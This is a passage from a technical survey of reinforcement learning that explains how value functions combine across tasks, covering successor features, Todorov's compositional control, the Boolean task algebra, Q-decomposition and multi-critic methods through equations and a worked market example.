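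The approach works for complex bodies. *BFM-Zero* (2025) trains a humanoid control model in a simulator without rewards, using recordings of unlabelled movements as well. Users can make it follow a motion or maximise a reward without retraining. Training such models may also become simpler. Many learn their features by estimating which states each policy will visit, which is hard to do reliably. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) reports competitive results from features that predict the next state, as long as training keeps those features distinct.

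*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) points out that even a perfectly trained model with *d* features is guaranteed to be optimal only for a *d*-dimensional family of rewards. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) derives the features that give the best expected performance when future tasks are unknown, but in a large environment no finite set of features can express every reward.

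The way a model translates a reward into weights can cause further losses. Most models use least squares, which minimises the average squared error over all states. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can go wrong when only a few states have high rewards. The fit then mostly reflects the many ordinary states and may rank some of them above the goal. The paper also proves that the resulting loss is at most the largest error in the fitted reward multiplied by a measure of how differently the chosen policy and the best policy distribute their visits among states.

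Their remedy keeps the fitted reward close to the least-squares solution but widens the gap between high-reward and low-reward states. With one widely used type of model, this raised a simulated ant's success rate in a medium-sized maze from 77.5 to 88.8 per cent, but lowered it in one of the large mazes from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent. The remedy can only select a better policy from those the model has already learned.

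The learned values also still contain errors. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that biased value estimates can reduce a policy to imitating its training data, and uses more expressive networks to make the estimates more accurate.

Chandrasekar and Machado (2026), in *The Laplacian Keyboard*, measured how far zero-shot policies fall short of achievable performance. The features they used are patterns over the environment's states, ordered from smooth to rapidly varying. On simulated running and walking tasks, the benefit of adding features levelled off between 20 and 50 features. For a four-legged robot, a single feature worked best, because it captured the height of the torso and extra features made training harder. Agents trained from scratch on a single task still did substantially better than the zero-shot policies.

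They then added a player that chose new weights every five steps, and trained it for 200,000 steps on each task. With 50 features, the player improved on the zero-shot return by an average of 72 per cent for a two-legged walker and 26 per cent for the four-legged robot, but did not improve on it on average for a simulated cheetah. The player can produce behaviour that no single weighting produces, but only after training on the new task.

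## Combining tasks with AND, OR and NOT

For some tasks, an agent can compute the exact optimal values from values it has already learned, without correction or further training. In all known cases, the tasks end and differ only in how good each ending is.

### Adding exponentiated values

In *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, Todorov (2009) described a class of control problems in which values add exactly after exponentiation. Without control, the system moves from state *x* to state *x*′ with probability *p*(*x*′|*x*). A controller can change these probabilities, as long as it doesn't make an impossible move possible. Each change adds a cost equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities depart from the old ones. Each state also has a running cost *q*(*x*), and each end state has a final cost *f*(*x*).

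Let *v*(*x*) be the lowest expected total cost from state *x*. Todorov works with the desirability of a state, *z* = exp(−*v*), which is high where little cost remains. Under the optimal controller it satisfies

$$z(x) = e^{-q(x)} \sum_{x'} p(x'|x)\, z(x')$$

This equation contains no maximum, so it is linear, and a weighted sum of solutions is also a solution. Suppose several problems have the same drift, running costs and end states, and differ only in their final costs. If a new problem's desirability is a weighted sum of theirs at the end states, it is the same weighted sum everywhere. In terms of final costs, the condition is

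$$f(x) = -\log \sum_k w_k\, e^{-f_k(x)}$$

This amounts to a soft OR. Suppose two problems have one target each, and in each problem the final cost is 0 at the target and 10 everywhere else. If both problems have a weight of one half, the combined final cost is 0.69 at either target and 10 elsewhere, so the controller should reach one target or the other.

The best combined controller is a mixture of the component controllers, in which controller *k*'s share is proportional to *w*_k *z*_k(*x*). If the cost of finishing from the current state is 1 for the first task and 3 for the second, equal weights give the first controller a share of 88 per cent. The shares change as the system moves, although the weights stay fixed. In Todorov's preliminary model of a human arm with two distant targets, the hand went to one or the other depending on where it started, and could switch targets if something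 pushed it.

### OR for learned values

Todorov's method requires a model of the drift. Van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for soft Q-functions, which an agent can learn from experience. For non-negative weights that add up to 1,

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = \alpha \log \sum_k w_k \exp\left(Q_k^{*}(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

where α is the temperature and the rewards at the end states combine by the same formula. Instead of rewarding entropy directly, their version penalises departures from a reference policy, such as choosing uniformly at random.

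The theorem assumes that all the tasks have the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics, and that their rewards differ only at the end states. It also assumes that rewards are not discounted, and that any policy that might never reach an end state has a value that is unbounded below.

Giving a component the weight *w* has the same effect as adding α log *w* to its values, where α is the temperature. A weight of 0.1 therefore lowers them by 2.3 at a temperature of 1, but by only 0.023 at a temperature of 0.01. At zero temperature the weights have no effect, and the combined value is the largest component value.

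Taking the maximum avoids the optimism error because an agent pursuing "apples or books" can ignore one of them. The agent can follow the policy of the component with the highest value until the end, so it can bring about the future on which that value is based. At the market, the agent takes something immediately if waiting is penalized.

Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the rule in a video game with six objects, either squares or circles, in three colours. They trained one network to collect purple objects and another to collect blue ones, for 1.5 million steps each. When the agent acted on the maximum of the two Q-functions, it took the shortest path to an object of either colour. In another test, at a temperature of 1, changing the weights on collecting a purple circle and collecting a beige square changed how often the agent collected each.

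Their counterexample shows that the assumption of deterministic outcomes is necessary. In it, an agent chooses once among three actions, which lead to three end states with the following probabilities.

| Action | Red | Purple | Blue | Larger of purple and blue | Purple or blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

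Action c is certain to satisfy "purple or blue", but taking the maximum of the values leads the agent to choose a or b instead. The maximum doesn't reflect that, under c, the agent gets blue whenever it misses purple. Adding the values would give the right choice here, because this is the last decision and the agent can't end in both places. Todorov's result allows for chance because the controller itself sets the probabilities of the next state.

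### Why AND needs more information

The maximum can combine tasks with OR, but no equally simple operation combines them with AND. An ordinary value function usually measures how quickly the agent can reach the nearest rewarded ending. If two tasks share one rewarded ending, but each also has a nearer one of its own, neither value function contains information about the shared ending. Averaging soft values only approximates AND, and even the averaged reward gives partial credit for endings that satisfy only one task.

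Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with extended value functions, which take a goal *g* as an additional input. The goal is one of the possible end states, and the reward becomes

$$\bar r(s,g,a) = \begin{cases} \bar r_{\min} & \text{if } s \text{ is an end state other than } g \\ r(s,a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The penalty *r̄*_min is so large that, if the agent can reach *g*, ending anywhere else is never better. The extended value *Q̄*(*s*, *g*, *a*) is therefore the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and then following the best route to *g*, even if *g* is worthless for the task. The maximum of this value over all goals is the ordinary optimal value.

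The agent can then combine two tasks goal by goal:

$$\begin{aligned}
\bar Q_{1 \text{ AND } 2} &= \min(\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2) \\
\bar Q_{1 \text{ OR } 2} &= \max(\bar Q_1, \bar Q_2) \\
\bar Q_{\text{NOT } 1} &= \bar Q_{\text{all}} + \bar Q_{\text{none}} - \bar Q_1
\end{aligned}$$

*Q̄*_all is the value function for the universal task, in which every ending earns the high reward, and *Q̄*_none is the value function for the empty task, in which every ending earns the low reward. NOT reflects a value function between these two limits, swapping good endings and bad ones. The agent then takes the action with the highest combined value for any single goal.

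The guarantee depends on the following assumptions:

- all tasks have the same states, actions, dynamics and end states;
- every action has a certain outcome;
- the rewards before the end are the same for every task;
- there is no discounting, and never finishing is unboundedly bad;
- for the full laws of Boolean logic, each ending earns one of only two rewards.

Under these assumptions the best route to a given ending is the same for every task. If each ending has a fixed reward, an extended value for an ending the agent can reach splits into two parts:

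$$\bar Q_i^{*}(s,g,a) = G(s,g,a) + r_i(g)$$

*G* is the total reward collected on the way to *g*, which is the same for every task, and *r*_i(*g*) is the reward for arriving at *g* in task *i*. The smaller of *G* + *r*₁ and *G* + *r*₂ is *G* plus the smaller of *r*₁ and *r*₂, which equals the extended value for the AND task. The proofs for OR and NOT work the same way.

### Dinner again

To fit the market example to these assumptions, we can treat its five ways of finishing as five end states and subtract 0.1 per move instead of discounting. The first task is to end with some apples, and the second is to end with some books. Each gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. All five endings are two moves from the start, so the extended values at the start for the first move towards each ending are as follows.

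| Ending | Some apples | Some books | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apples from the market | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Books from the market | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Apples from the house | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Books from the house | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Dinner | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only dinner satisfies both tasks, so the agent goes to the house and eats it. Summed values and GPI over the apple and book policies both sent the agent to the market. Taking the minimum of the ordinary values wouldn't reliably send it to the house either, because the minimum is 0.8 for both destinations. An agent that chose the market would wait there forever, because waiting scores 0.8 and taking either good scores −0.1.

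Now suppose dinner provides only 0.1 of each good, for a total of 0.2, far below the 1 available at the market. The AND agent still eats dinner because it provides some apples and some books. The two tasks record only whether the agent gets each good, not how much, so the agent can't tell a poor compromise from a good one.

Using the actual amounts as rewards at the end states restores some of this information. The proof for minimum and maximum still works, because only the laws of Boolean logic require two-valued rewards. (If an ending is worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, so is its negation, and "apples and not apples" earns 0.5 instead of 0.) *Composition and Zero-Shot Transfer with Lattice Structures in Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2025) extends the theory to arbitrary rewards using lattices, which are more general than Boolean algebras. An agent with graded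 rewards would prefer a dinner of (0.6, 0.6) to one of (0.1, 0.1). But it would still prefer the (0.1, 0.1) dinner to a full load of apples alone, because the minimum depends only on the good the agent gets less of.

Averaging the graded extended values would give the right choice in both cases. By the equation above, the average for each ending is *G* plus the average reward there, so it has no optimism error. The average reward is 0.6 for the original dinner, 0.1 for the poor one and 0.5 for either good at the market. The agent therefore eats the original dinner but goes to the market if dinner is poor. This works because extended values keep each ending separate, so the agent never adds up rewards from two incompatible futures. Logic is a convenient way to describe tasks, but it isn't essential to this result.

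NOT also handles aversions better than a negative weight on an ordinary value function does. "Apples and not books" selects the two endings with only apples. But an agent that dislikes both goods can't wait at the market forever, as it could in the original example, because every extra move here reduces its total reward.

### Sixteen tasks from two

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested the algebra in a grid with four rooms and a possible goal at the centre of each. Each step gave a reward of -0.1, and reaching a correct goal gave 2. The agent learned two base tasks, reaching either top room and reaching either left room. It could then solve "top and left", "top or left but not both", and "neither top nor left" without further training. The last task leads to the bottom-right room, which neither base task rewards. The agent could reach it because its learning method updates the values for every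 ending found so far, whether or not the current task rewards it.

With AND, OR and NOT, *K* base tasks can express up to 2^(2^*K*) combinations, which is 16 for two base tasks and 256 for three. With OR alone, the number is 2^*K* − 1. In a version with 40 goals, the agent needed 7 base tasks, while a method limited to OR needed 40. An extended value function took more experience to learn than an ordinary one, by a roughly constant factor.

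The count of 16 tasks is less dramatic than it sounds, because each task is a set of rooms to end in, and four rooms have 16 subsets. Two yes-or-no labels are enough to tell four rooms apart, so logical operations on the labels can pick out any set of rooms.

The researchers also used the video game from the earlier OR experiments. A network took images of the current state and the goal as input and learned two tasks, collecting blue objects and collecting squares. Combining the learned values let the agent collect a blue square, anything blue or square, or anything blue or square but not both.

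Further tests in the four rooms broke some of the assumptions by adding rewards along the way, letting different tasks end in different places and making the agent's moves sometimes slip. The combined policies were still optimal or close to it for most of the 16 tasks.

### How much do the components contribute?

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, prove that the base tasks are redundant. When there are only two possible rewards and outcomes are deterministic, any task's extended value function can be assembled from those of the universal task and the empty task. Its values are the universal task's for each ending that the task rewards and the empty task's for every other ending. An agent that has learned these two functions can therefore solve any combination by working out which endings the combination rewards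 and copying the corresponding values. The algebra's inventors had already noted the pattern in a 2022 follow-up, *Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition*, but had not worked out its consequences.

The agent doesn't strictly need even two functions. For any ending it can reach, the universal and empty values differ by a constant, the gap between the high and low rewards. In the market example, they are 0.8 and −0.2 for every ending. So the agent only has to learn how to reach each ending and how much reward it loses on the way.

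The apple component then only lists the endings that include apples, and the book component does the same for books. AND takes the overlap of the two lists. Neither component contains separate information about how to act, since both use the same learned routes. The algebra therefore finds the dinner that summed values and GPI missed, but it does so because the agent learned in advance how to reach dinner and every other ending.

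The lists can still be useful. Someone who wants a blue square can ask for "blue and square" without identifying every suitable object, and the agent might have to learn from experience which objects count as blue. But recognising objects is different from having a separately learned policy for each value.

In grids with up to 16 goals, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found that copying values from the two functions reached optimal performance with less training than combining base tasks. Both methods performed equally well once training converged. In the video game, the base-task method needed fewer training steps per value function but more in total, because it had more functions to learn.

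### When actions have uncertain outcomes

When outcomes are random, the best way to act can depend on the whole set of acceptable goals. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove this with an example in which the agent has one action for every non-empty set of goals. Each action leads to a random goal in its set and carries a penalty of 0.5 divided by the square of the set's size, so actions with smaller sets have larger penalties.

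With two goals, aiming at one of them carries a penalty of 0.5, and leaving the outcome to chance carries a penalty of 0.125. If the agent accepts only one of the goals, aiming at it returns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while the gamble returns 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375. If it accepts either, the gamble returns 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, and aiming still returns 0.5. With any number of goals, each set of acceptable goals likewise has its own best action. Ten goals would require 1,023 different actions, and the agent can't find them all by taking the maximum over the values of a few policies. Some special classes of problems with random outcomes, such as Todorov's, do allow exact combination.

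*Generalisation in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning through Logical Composition* gives approximate guarantees in the form of bounds on how well a combined policy performs on a new task. Its agent combines existing skills logically to decide whether they are good enough for the task or whether to learn a new one. If it learns a new skill, it starts from the combined policy.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also varied how often moves slipped in their grids. Both ways of combining values stayed close to the optimum when moves rarely slipped, but fell short of it when half of all moves did, and the base-task method fell further short. In the grid with 16 goals, its average return was 0.51 lower than the copying method's on tasks with 20 to 40 per cent of their terms negated, and 1.34 lower on tasks with 60 to 80 per cent negated. They suspect that NOT amplifies errors because it combines three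 estimated value functions. The difference disappeared in the video game, where only one of the five tasks used NOT.

### Tasks with several stages

AND can describe an ending with two properties, but not doing one thing and then another. *Skill Machines* (Nangue Tasse, Jarvis and colleagues, 2022) adds a way to describe such sequences. A skill machine has a set of internal states, each with its own logical combination of goals to pursue. When the agent achieves the goals for the current state, the machine moves to the next state. A task can also include constraints, such as never entering a certain area, and the agent keeps track of any it has violated.

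Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof's agents learned to reliably complete tasks in a grid, like delivering coffee to an office without breaking any decorations, or visiting four rooms in order. Copying values made combining skills faster, but it didn't reduce training because the method already learned only the universal and empty value functions.

Completing every stage doesn't guarantee the best overall route. Each skill is optimized only for its own stage, so an agent sent for coffee goes to the nearest machine, even if a slightly more distant one is next to the office.

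## Values learned separately and values learned together

Each component can learn the value of what the whole agent will do, rather than what the agent would do if that component alone controlled it from then on. The components' values then add up to exactly the total value of the agent's behavior, even when their goals conflict.

### Why values add up under one policy

Let the combined reward be a weighted sum of the component rewards, with the same discount factor for all of them. For any policy π,

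$$\begin{aligned}
Q^{\pi}(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, r_{i,t} \,\Big|\, s,a\right] \\
&= \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_{i,t} \,\Big|\, s,a\right] = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)
\end{aligned}$$

where *r*_i,t is component *i*'s reward *t* steps from now. The second line moves the sum over components outside the expectation, which works because all the components share one policy. The optimism error therefore comes entirely from mixing the values of different policies, and adding is harmless in itself.

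The identity holds even for negative weights and bad policies. It fails if the components have different discount rates, because the total is then no longer the discounted value of the combined reward.

In the market example, the best joint policy is to go to the house and eat dinner. Suppose that under this policy the agent would take apples if it were at the market. The component values are then as follows.

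| State | Action | Apple value | Book value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | go to the market | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| S | go to the house | 0.54 | 0.54 | 1.08 |
| M | take apples | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M | take books | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | wait | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| H | take apples | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| H | take books | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| H | eat dinner | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Every total equals the true optimal value. Waiting at the market no longer has the highest total, because the agent would take apples on the next step and the book component would receive no reward.

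If the joint policy took books at the market instead, the trip there would be worth 0 in apples and 0.9 in books. The totals would stay the same. So the component values can depend on how the agent breaks a tie, even when the component rewards are fixed.

### Learning from the actions the agent takes

These values depend on the joint policy, but the agent needs them to choose that policy. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe an agent that learns the values and the policy together. It consists of subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. Each subagent reports a value for every action to an arbitrator, which adds up the values for each action and takes the action with the highest total.

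Each subagent learns with Sarsa, an algorithm that updates values using the action the agent takes next:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \eta\left[r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\right]$$

Here *a*′ is that next action and η is the learning rate. Adding the updates of all the subagents gives

$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{\Sigma}(s,a) + \eta\left[r + \gamma\, Q_{\Sigma}(s',a') - Q_{\Sigma}(s,a)\right]$$

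which is the update of a single Sarsa learner on the combined reward. The subagents therefore reach the global optimum whenever the single learner would. Roughly, this requires the agent to keep trying every action while its random exploration gradually fades.

A component's value can fall even when training is going well. While the agent would still take apples at the house, the trip there is worth 0.63 in apples and nothing in books. Once it has learned to eat dinner instead, the trip is worth 0.54 in apples and 0.54 in books.

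Russell and Zimdars also showed that the agent learns a suboptimal policy if each subagent uses Q-learning. That algorithm replaces *Q*_i(*s*′, *a*′) with component *i*'s highest value for any next action, whether or not the agent would take it. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) call this an illusion of control in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Their agents divide their confidence among several moral theories and, for each theory, learn the value of the compromise policy they follow.

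The equivalence with a single learner assumes constant weights. Ecoffet and Lehman divided each theory's values by how much they typically vary between actions, so that a theory's influence would not depend on its units. This spread depends on the policy, so the effective weights change during training. The method converges if the spreads settle, as they did in the experiments.

### Three assumptions about what happens next

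Laroche and colleagues compared three rules for training components, which they call advisors. The egocentric rule trains each advisor as if the agent will later take the actions with the highest value for that advisor. This rule produces the optimal values whose sum creates attractors. The agnostic rule trains each advisor as if later actions will be random, and the empathic rule as if they will be the ones the whole agent would choose. The table applies the rules to the market example.

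| Rule | Value of waiting at the market | Value of going to the market | Value of going to the house | Actual return from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.26 | 0 |
| Agnostic | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.9 |
| Empathic | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

Agnostic values add up exactly because every advisor evaluates the same random policy. Choosing the action with the highest summed value is one round of policy improvement, so the agent does at least as well as it would by acting randomly. It also can't get stuck at the market. If staying put earns nothing, the value of staying is the discounted average of the values of all actions in that state, so when that average is positive, some other action must have a higher value.

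The average can be negative near danger, and then the agent may stay where it is. Suppose it can stay on a riverbank or step onto a short bridge. On the bridge, going forward gives a reward of 1, going back returns it to the bank, and stepping off either side gives a reward of −10. Going forward or falling ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.9, stepping onto the bridge is worth −5.2 under the random policy, and staying on the bank is worth −4.3. The agent therefore stays on the bank forever, although crossing would give it a discounted reward of 0.9.

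The empathic rule gives the optimal policy if every advisor can observe the full state. Let *f*(*s*′) be the action with the highest total in the next state. Adding the advisors' equations gives

$$Q_{\Sigma}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q_{\Sigma}(s', f(s'))\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\Sigma}(s',a')\right]$$

and the optimal action value is the only solution. This is also the equation behind Q-learning on the combined reward. Q-learning therefore works for components as long as they all use the same next action, chosen by the total.

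Advisors are most useful when each observes only a small part of the state, but Laroche and colleagues have no guarantee that the empathic rule converges in this case. An advisor for one fruit that observes only the agent's position can't predict where the agent will go next, because that also depends on the other fruits and the ghosts.

They tested all three rules in the Pac-Boy maze, where the egocentric agent with a discount factor of 0.9 had settled in the centre. The agnostic agent did better but rarely ate all the fruit, often leaving the last few pieces because even distant ghosts lowered its values so much. The empathic agent was close to optimal after about 200,000 steps, although its advisors saw only part of the state. A deep Q-network (DQN), a standard learner with one value function for the whole game, was still far from optimal.

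With a discount factor of 0.4, the egocentric agent learned a little faster than the empathic agent and finished games about 20 turns sooner. But the empathic agent handled noisy rewards much better. It beat this egocentric agent even when the noise in its own rewards had 100 times the variance.

### Evidence in favour of separate learning

Several experiments have found large benefits from splitting one learner into several, although this seems to gain nothing if a single learner on the combined reward is already optimal in theory.

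van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, gave one neural network several outputs, called heads, each of which learns the value of one component reward. The agent acts on the sum. In a 10-by-10 grid with five fruits, this agent clearly outperformed a DQN with an identical network. The only difference was that the DQN learned from the error in the total, while the other agent learned from the error in each head. Removing irrelevant inputs from each head improved the split agent further, but the same change made the DQN worse.

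In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the method scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with a human reference score of 15,693 and 6,673 for the best earlier learning system. The agent used almost 1,800 value functions, each for reaching one place in a maze. The designers gave it considerable help by supplying the positions of all objects and their point values. But extracting the objects from the images doesn't explain the result, because a standard learner that received them as separate images scored only 2,423.

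These results contradict the theory less than they seem to. In the fruit task, the heads worked best when they evaluated a random policy. The value functions in Ms. Pac-Man also evaluated a random policy, so in both cases the sums had no optimism error. They did have the weakness of the agnostic rule. When few pellets remained, the values for avoiding ghosts outweighed the rest, and the researchers had to rescale the heads for earning points.

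*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) is a better test of separately optimal values. It simulated an agent with four internal needs, such as water and energy, whose levels fell over time. The agent had to keep all four levels near a target by moving between resources on a grid. One version used a single DQN, and the other used a smaller DQN for each need and added their values. Each version had about 1.09 million parameters in total. Each small network learned by ordinary Q-learning on its own reward, which is the egocentric rule.

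The single network needed a long period of random exploration to do well. The modular agent did as well or better when only 1 per cent of its actions were random from the start. It also stabilised its needs sooner. The researchers then fixed one need at a level far outside anything the agents had experienced. This disrupted the single network's control of the other three needs, and it did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them stable.

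*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (PNAS, 2023) extended the comparison to various environments. The modular agents again explored without being told to and adapted better to change. They also coped better with a growing number of needs.

The 2022 experiment has limited relevance to the optimism error because it used a discount factor of 0.5, which the researchers chose because it suited the single network best. A discount factor this low gives distant rewards little weight, so conflicts between the components over those rewards have little effect. Even the market in the example is not an attractor at this value.

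The two agents also had different objectives. Each module was rewarded for reducing the square of its own shortfall, while the single network was rewarded for reducing the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all the shortfalls. Four shortfalls of 2 are as bad as one shortfall of 4 when the modules' squares are added up (16 in both cases), but the one large shortfall is twice as bad by the single network's measure (16 versus 8). Some of the difference in behaviour could therefore come from the rewards rather than from splitting the network.

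### Why a worse target can give a better agent

The theorems about optimism compare exact values, but a learning agent has only estimates. Its total error includes the optimism error and the error from limited data and imperfect training. Splitting the reward can increase the optimism error and still reduce the total. In Pac-Boy, an advisor for one fruit has to learn values for just 76 positions, while the whole game has about 10²⁸ states.

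Separate components can also help the agent explore. When the agent looks for water, its food component learns about places the agent would not have visited in search of food. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflict between components produced the exploration in their experiment. Mistakes also did relatively little harm there, because resources never ran out and the agent could always go back.

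Training components together makes them harder to reuse. Suppose the joint policy in the market example would take books at the market, and books then lose all their value. Under the old policy, the trip to the market is worth 0 in apples and the trip to the house is worth 0.54. An agent that acts on these apple values goes to the house and takes apples there, for a return of 0.63. With separately learned apple values, it would go to the market for a return of 0.9.

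*Modularity in Reinforcement Learning via Algorithmic Independence in Credit Assignment* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) proves that the parts of an agent that value individual actions can be modified independently only if the feedback that trains each part is also independent. In a task where only the last of three decisions changed, an algorithm that met this condition adapted 13.9 times more efficiently than a standard one that did not. The same reasoning should apply to goals. A component trained on the whole agent's choices gets feedback that depends on every other component, so changing one goal makes the values learned for the others outdated.

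### Recent experiments with several value heads

Recent systems often learn a separate value function for each reward but evaluate all of them under one policy. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator on three rewards. Separate value heads did better on every reward than a single head for all three. The rest of the network was shared, so this is fairly direct evidence that predicting each reward's value separately helps.

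Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, used separate heads for completing the task and for grasping. Compared with an earlier method, success rose from 60 to 90 per cent at picking up and placing a banana, and from 25 to 95 per cent at moving a simulated block. They attribute much of the benefit to simpler learning targets, which make training more stable when camera images are noisy. But they also gave the arm and gripper controllers a shared value network, so these figures don't isolate the effect of using separate heads.

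Designers sometimes want something other than exact addition. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) trained a robot with separate value networks for walking, manipulation and the timing of foot contacts. It normalised each network's estimates of how much better an action was than average, then added them. This keeps frequent rewards from outweighing rare ones, but the result no longer corresponds to the original sum of rewards. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) departs further from exact addition by ranking the components. When two of them would change the policy in conflicting directions, it removes the part of the lower-priority change that opposes the higher-priority one.

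None of these experiments replicates the Princeton result, because their components all evaluate the policy the agent is following. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites the Princeton work in support of keeping objectives separate. It also concedes that having several drives doesn't rule out a single reward, because a fixed function can combine the drives into one number.

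### One total, many possible components

In all these agents, the designers decided what the components were. A network trained on a single combined reward comes with no such list. If its total value is *Q*₁ + *Q*₂, then for any function *f* of the state and action,

$$Q = (Q_1 + f) + (Q_2 - f)$$

The new parts fit the agent's behaviour exactly as well as the old ones. The market example has eight combinations of state and action, so an observer splitting the total in two can choose eight numbers freely.

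Requiring each part to be a genuine action value doesn't narrow the choice. Take any function *Q*₁ and define a reward by

$$r_1(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[Q_1(s', \pi(s'))\right]$$

where *Q*₁ counts as zero once the episode has ended. By construction, *Q*₁ is the value of the agent's policy π for this reward. The same definition gives a reward for *Q*₂, and the two rewards add up to the one the agent trained on. As van Seijen and colleagues note, a reward function has infinitely many decompositions.

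Three ways of splitting the values at the start of the market example show how different the resulting descriptions can be.

| Split | Go to the market | Go to the house |
|---|---|---|
| Apples and books | 0.9 + 0 | 0.54 + 0.54 |
| Two equal halves | 0.45 + 0.45 | 0.54 + 0.54 |
| Halves, with 5 moved between them at the market | 5.45 − 4.55 | 0.54 + 0.54 |

The agent goes to the house in every case. With apples and books, it gives up 0.36 in apples to gain 0.54 in books. With equal halves, both components assign the house a higher value, so there is no conflict. In the last row, one component values the market much more than the house, and the other values it much less.

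In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues explain an agent's choices by the trade-offs between meaningful types of reward. Such an explanation is only as well founded as the division of reward into those types. Someone who sees only the agent's choices knows even less, because different total values can lead to the same choices. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding the same amount to a component's value for every action in a state never changes which action is chosen.

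Most of the earlier theorems can't be applied without a definite split of the reward into components. If the components are apples and books, summing their optimal values overestimates the value of the trip to the market by 0.9. If they are two equal halves of the combined reward, the same policy is best for both and the error is zero. The bounds for soft values also depend on how much the component policies differ, and GPI needs a set of policies to evaluate. The additivity identity still applies, but it holds for every split, so finding parts that add up to the total is not evidence that the agent contains them.

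### What would identify the components?

Separate reward signals determine how value is divided into components during training. Given a component's reward and the agent's policy, only one value function satisfies the recursive equation. A researcher can also count the apples a trained agent collects and fit a value function to the counts. The fitted function correctly predicts how many apples the agent will collect, but this doesn't show that the agent's network calculates that number or uses it to choose actions.

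Interventions can test that. Suppose a researcher finds a part of the network that seems to carry the value of books and switches it off. If the remaining part carries the apple values in the table, the agent now prefers the market, by 0.9 to 0.54. If each part instead carries half of the total value, the agent still prefers the house. The test works only if the network has separable parts, and the network may store only the total.

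The Princeton perturbation was an intervention of this kind, although the researchers already knew how each agent was built. Its result is hard to interpret because all the networks received all four needs as inputs, and the fixed level was far outside their training range. The single network's trouble could therefore reflect poor extrapolation as well as the lack of separate components.

**Sparsity**, the assumption that each component depends on only a few features of the state, also limits how value can be divided among the components. Suppose one component depends only on the water level and the other only on the food level, and the two levels vary independently. A function added to one component and subtracted from the other can't depend on either level, so only one number per action remains free. In fruit collection, every component also depends on the agent's position, so any function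 of position and action can still be shifted between components. Van Seijen and colleagues' Ms. Pac-Man agent removes this freedom by setting a component's values to zero when its object is absent.

But sparsity, where each component depends on only a few features, is a better assumption for components that learned separately than for components that learned together. Under a joint policy, the value of one fruit depends on where the other fruits are, because those positions affect where the agent goes next. A search for sparse components could therefore miss components that learned together.

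## Weights that change with context, and values that score plans

An agent's learned values can stay the same while their importance changes. Barreto and colleagues suggest that the weight vector for hunger and thirst reflects "the taste of the agent" at the time. They also give the example of a producer whose production line stays much the same while the prices of its goods vary. The context then acts as a gate, a factor that sets how strongly each component counts.

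Changing the weights between tasks takes almost no work. Barreto, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours*, describe a commuter who knows a route of length 4 past a café that scores 3 for coffee and 5 for food. On a morning when the commuter is late and has already eaten, the weights are −1.5 for distance, 1 for coffee and 0 for food, so the route is worth −3. On a hungry morning the weight on food rises to 1, and the same route is worth 2, without the commuter having to relearn anything.

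### When the weights change on the way

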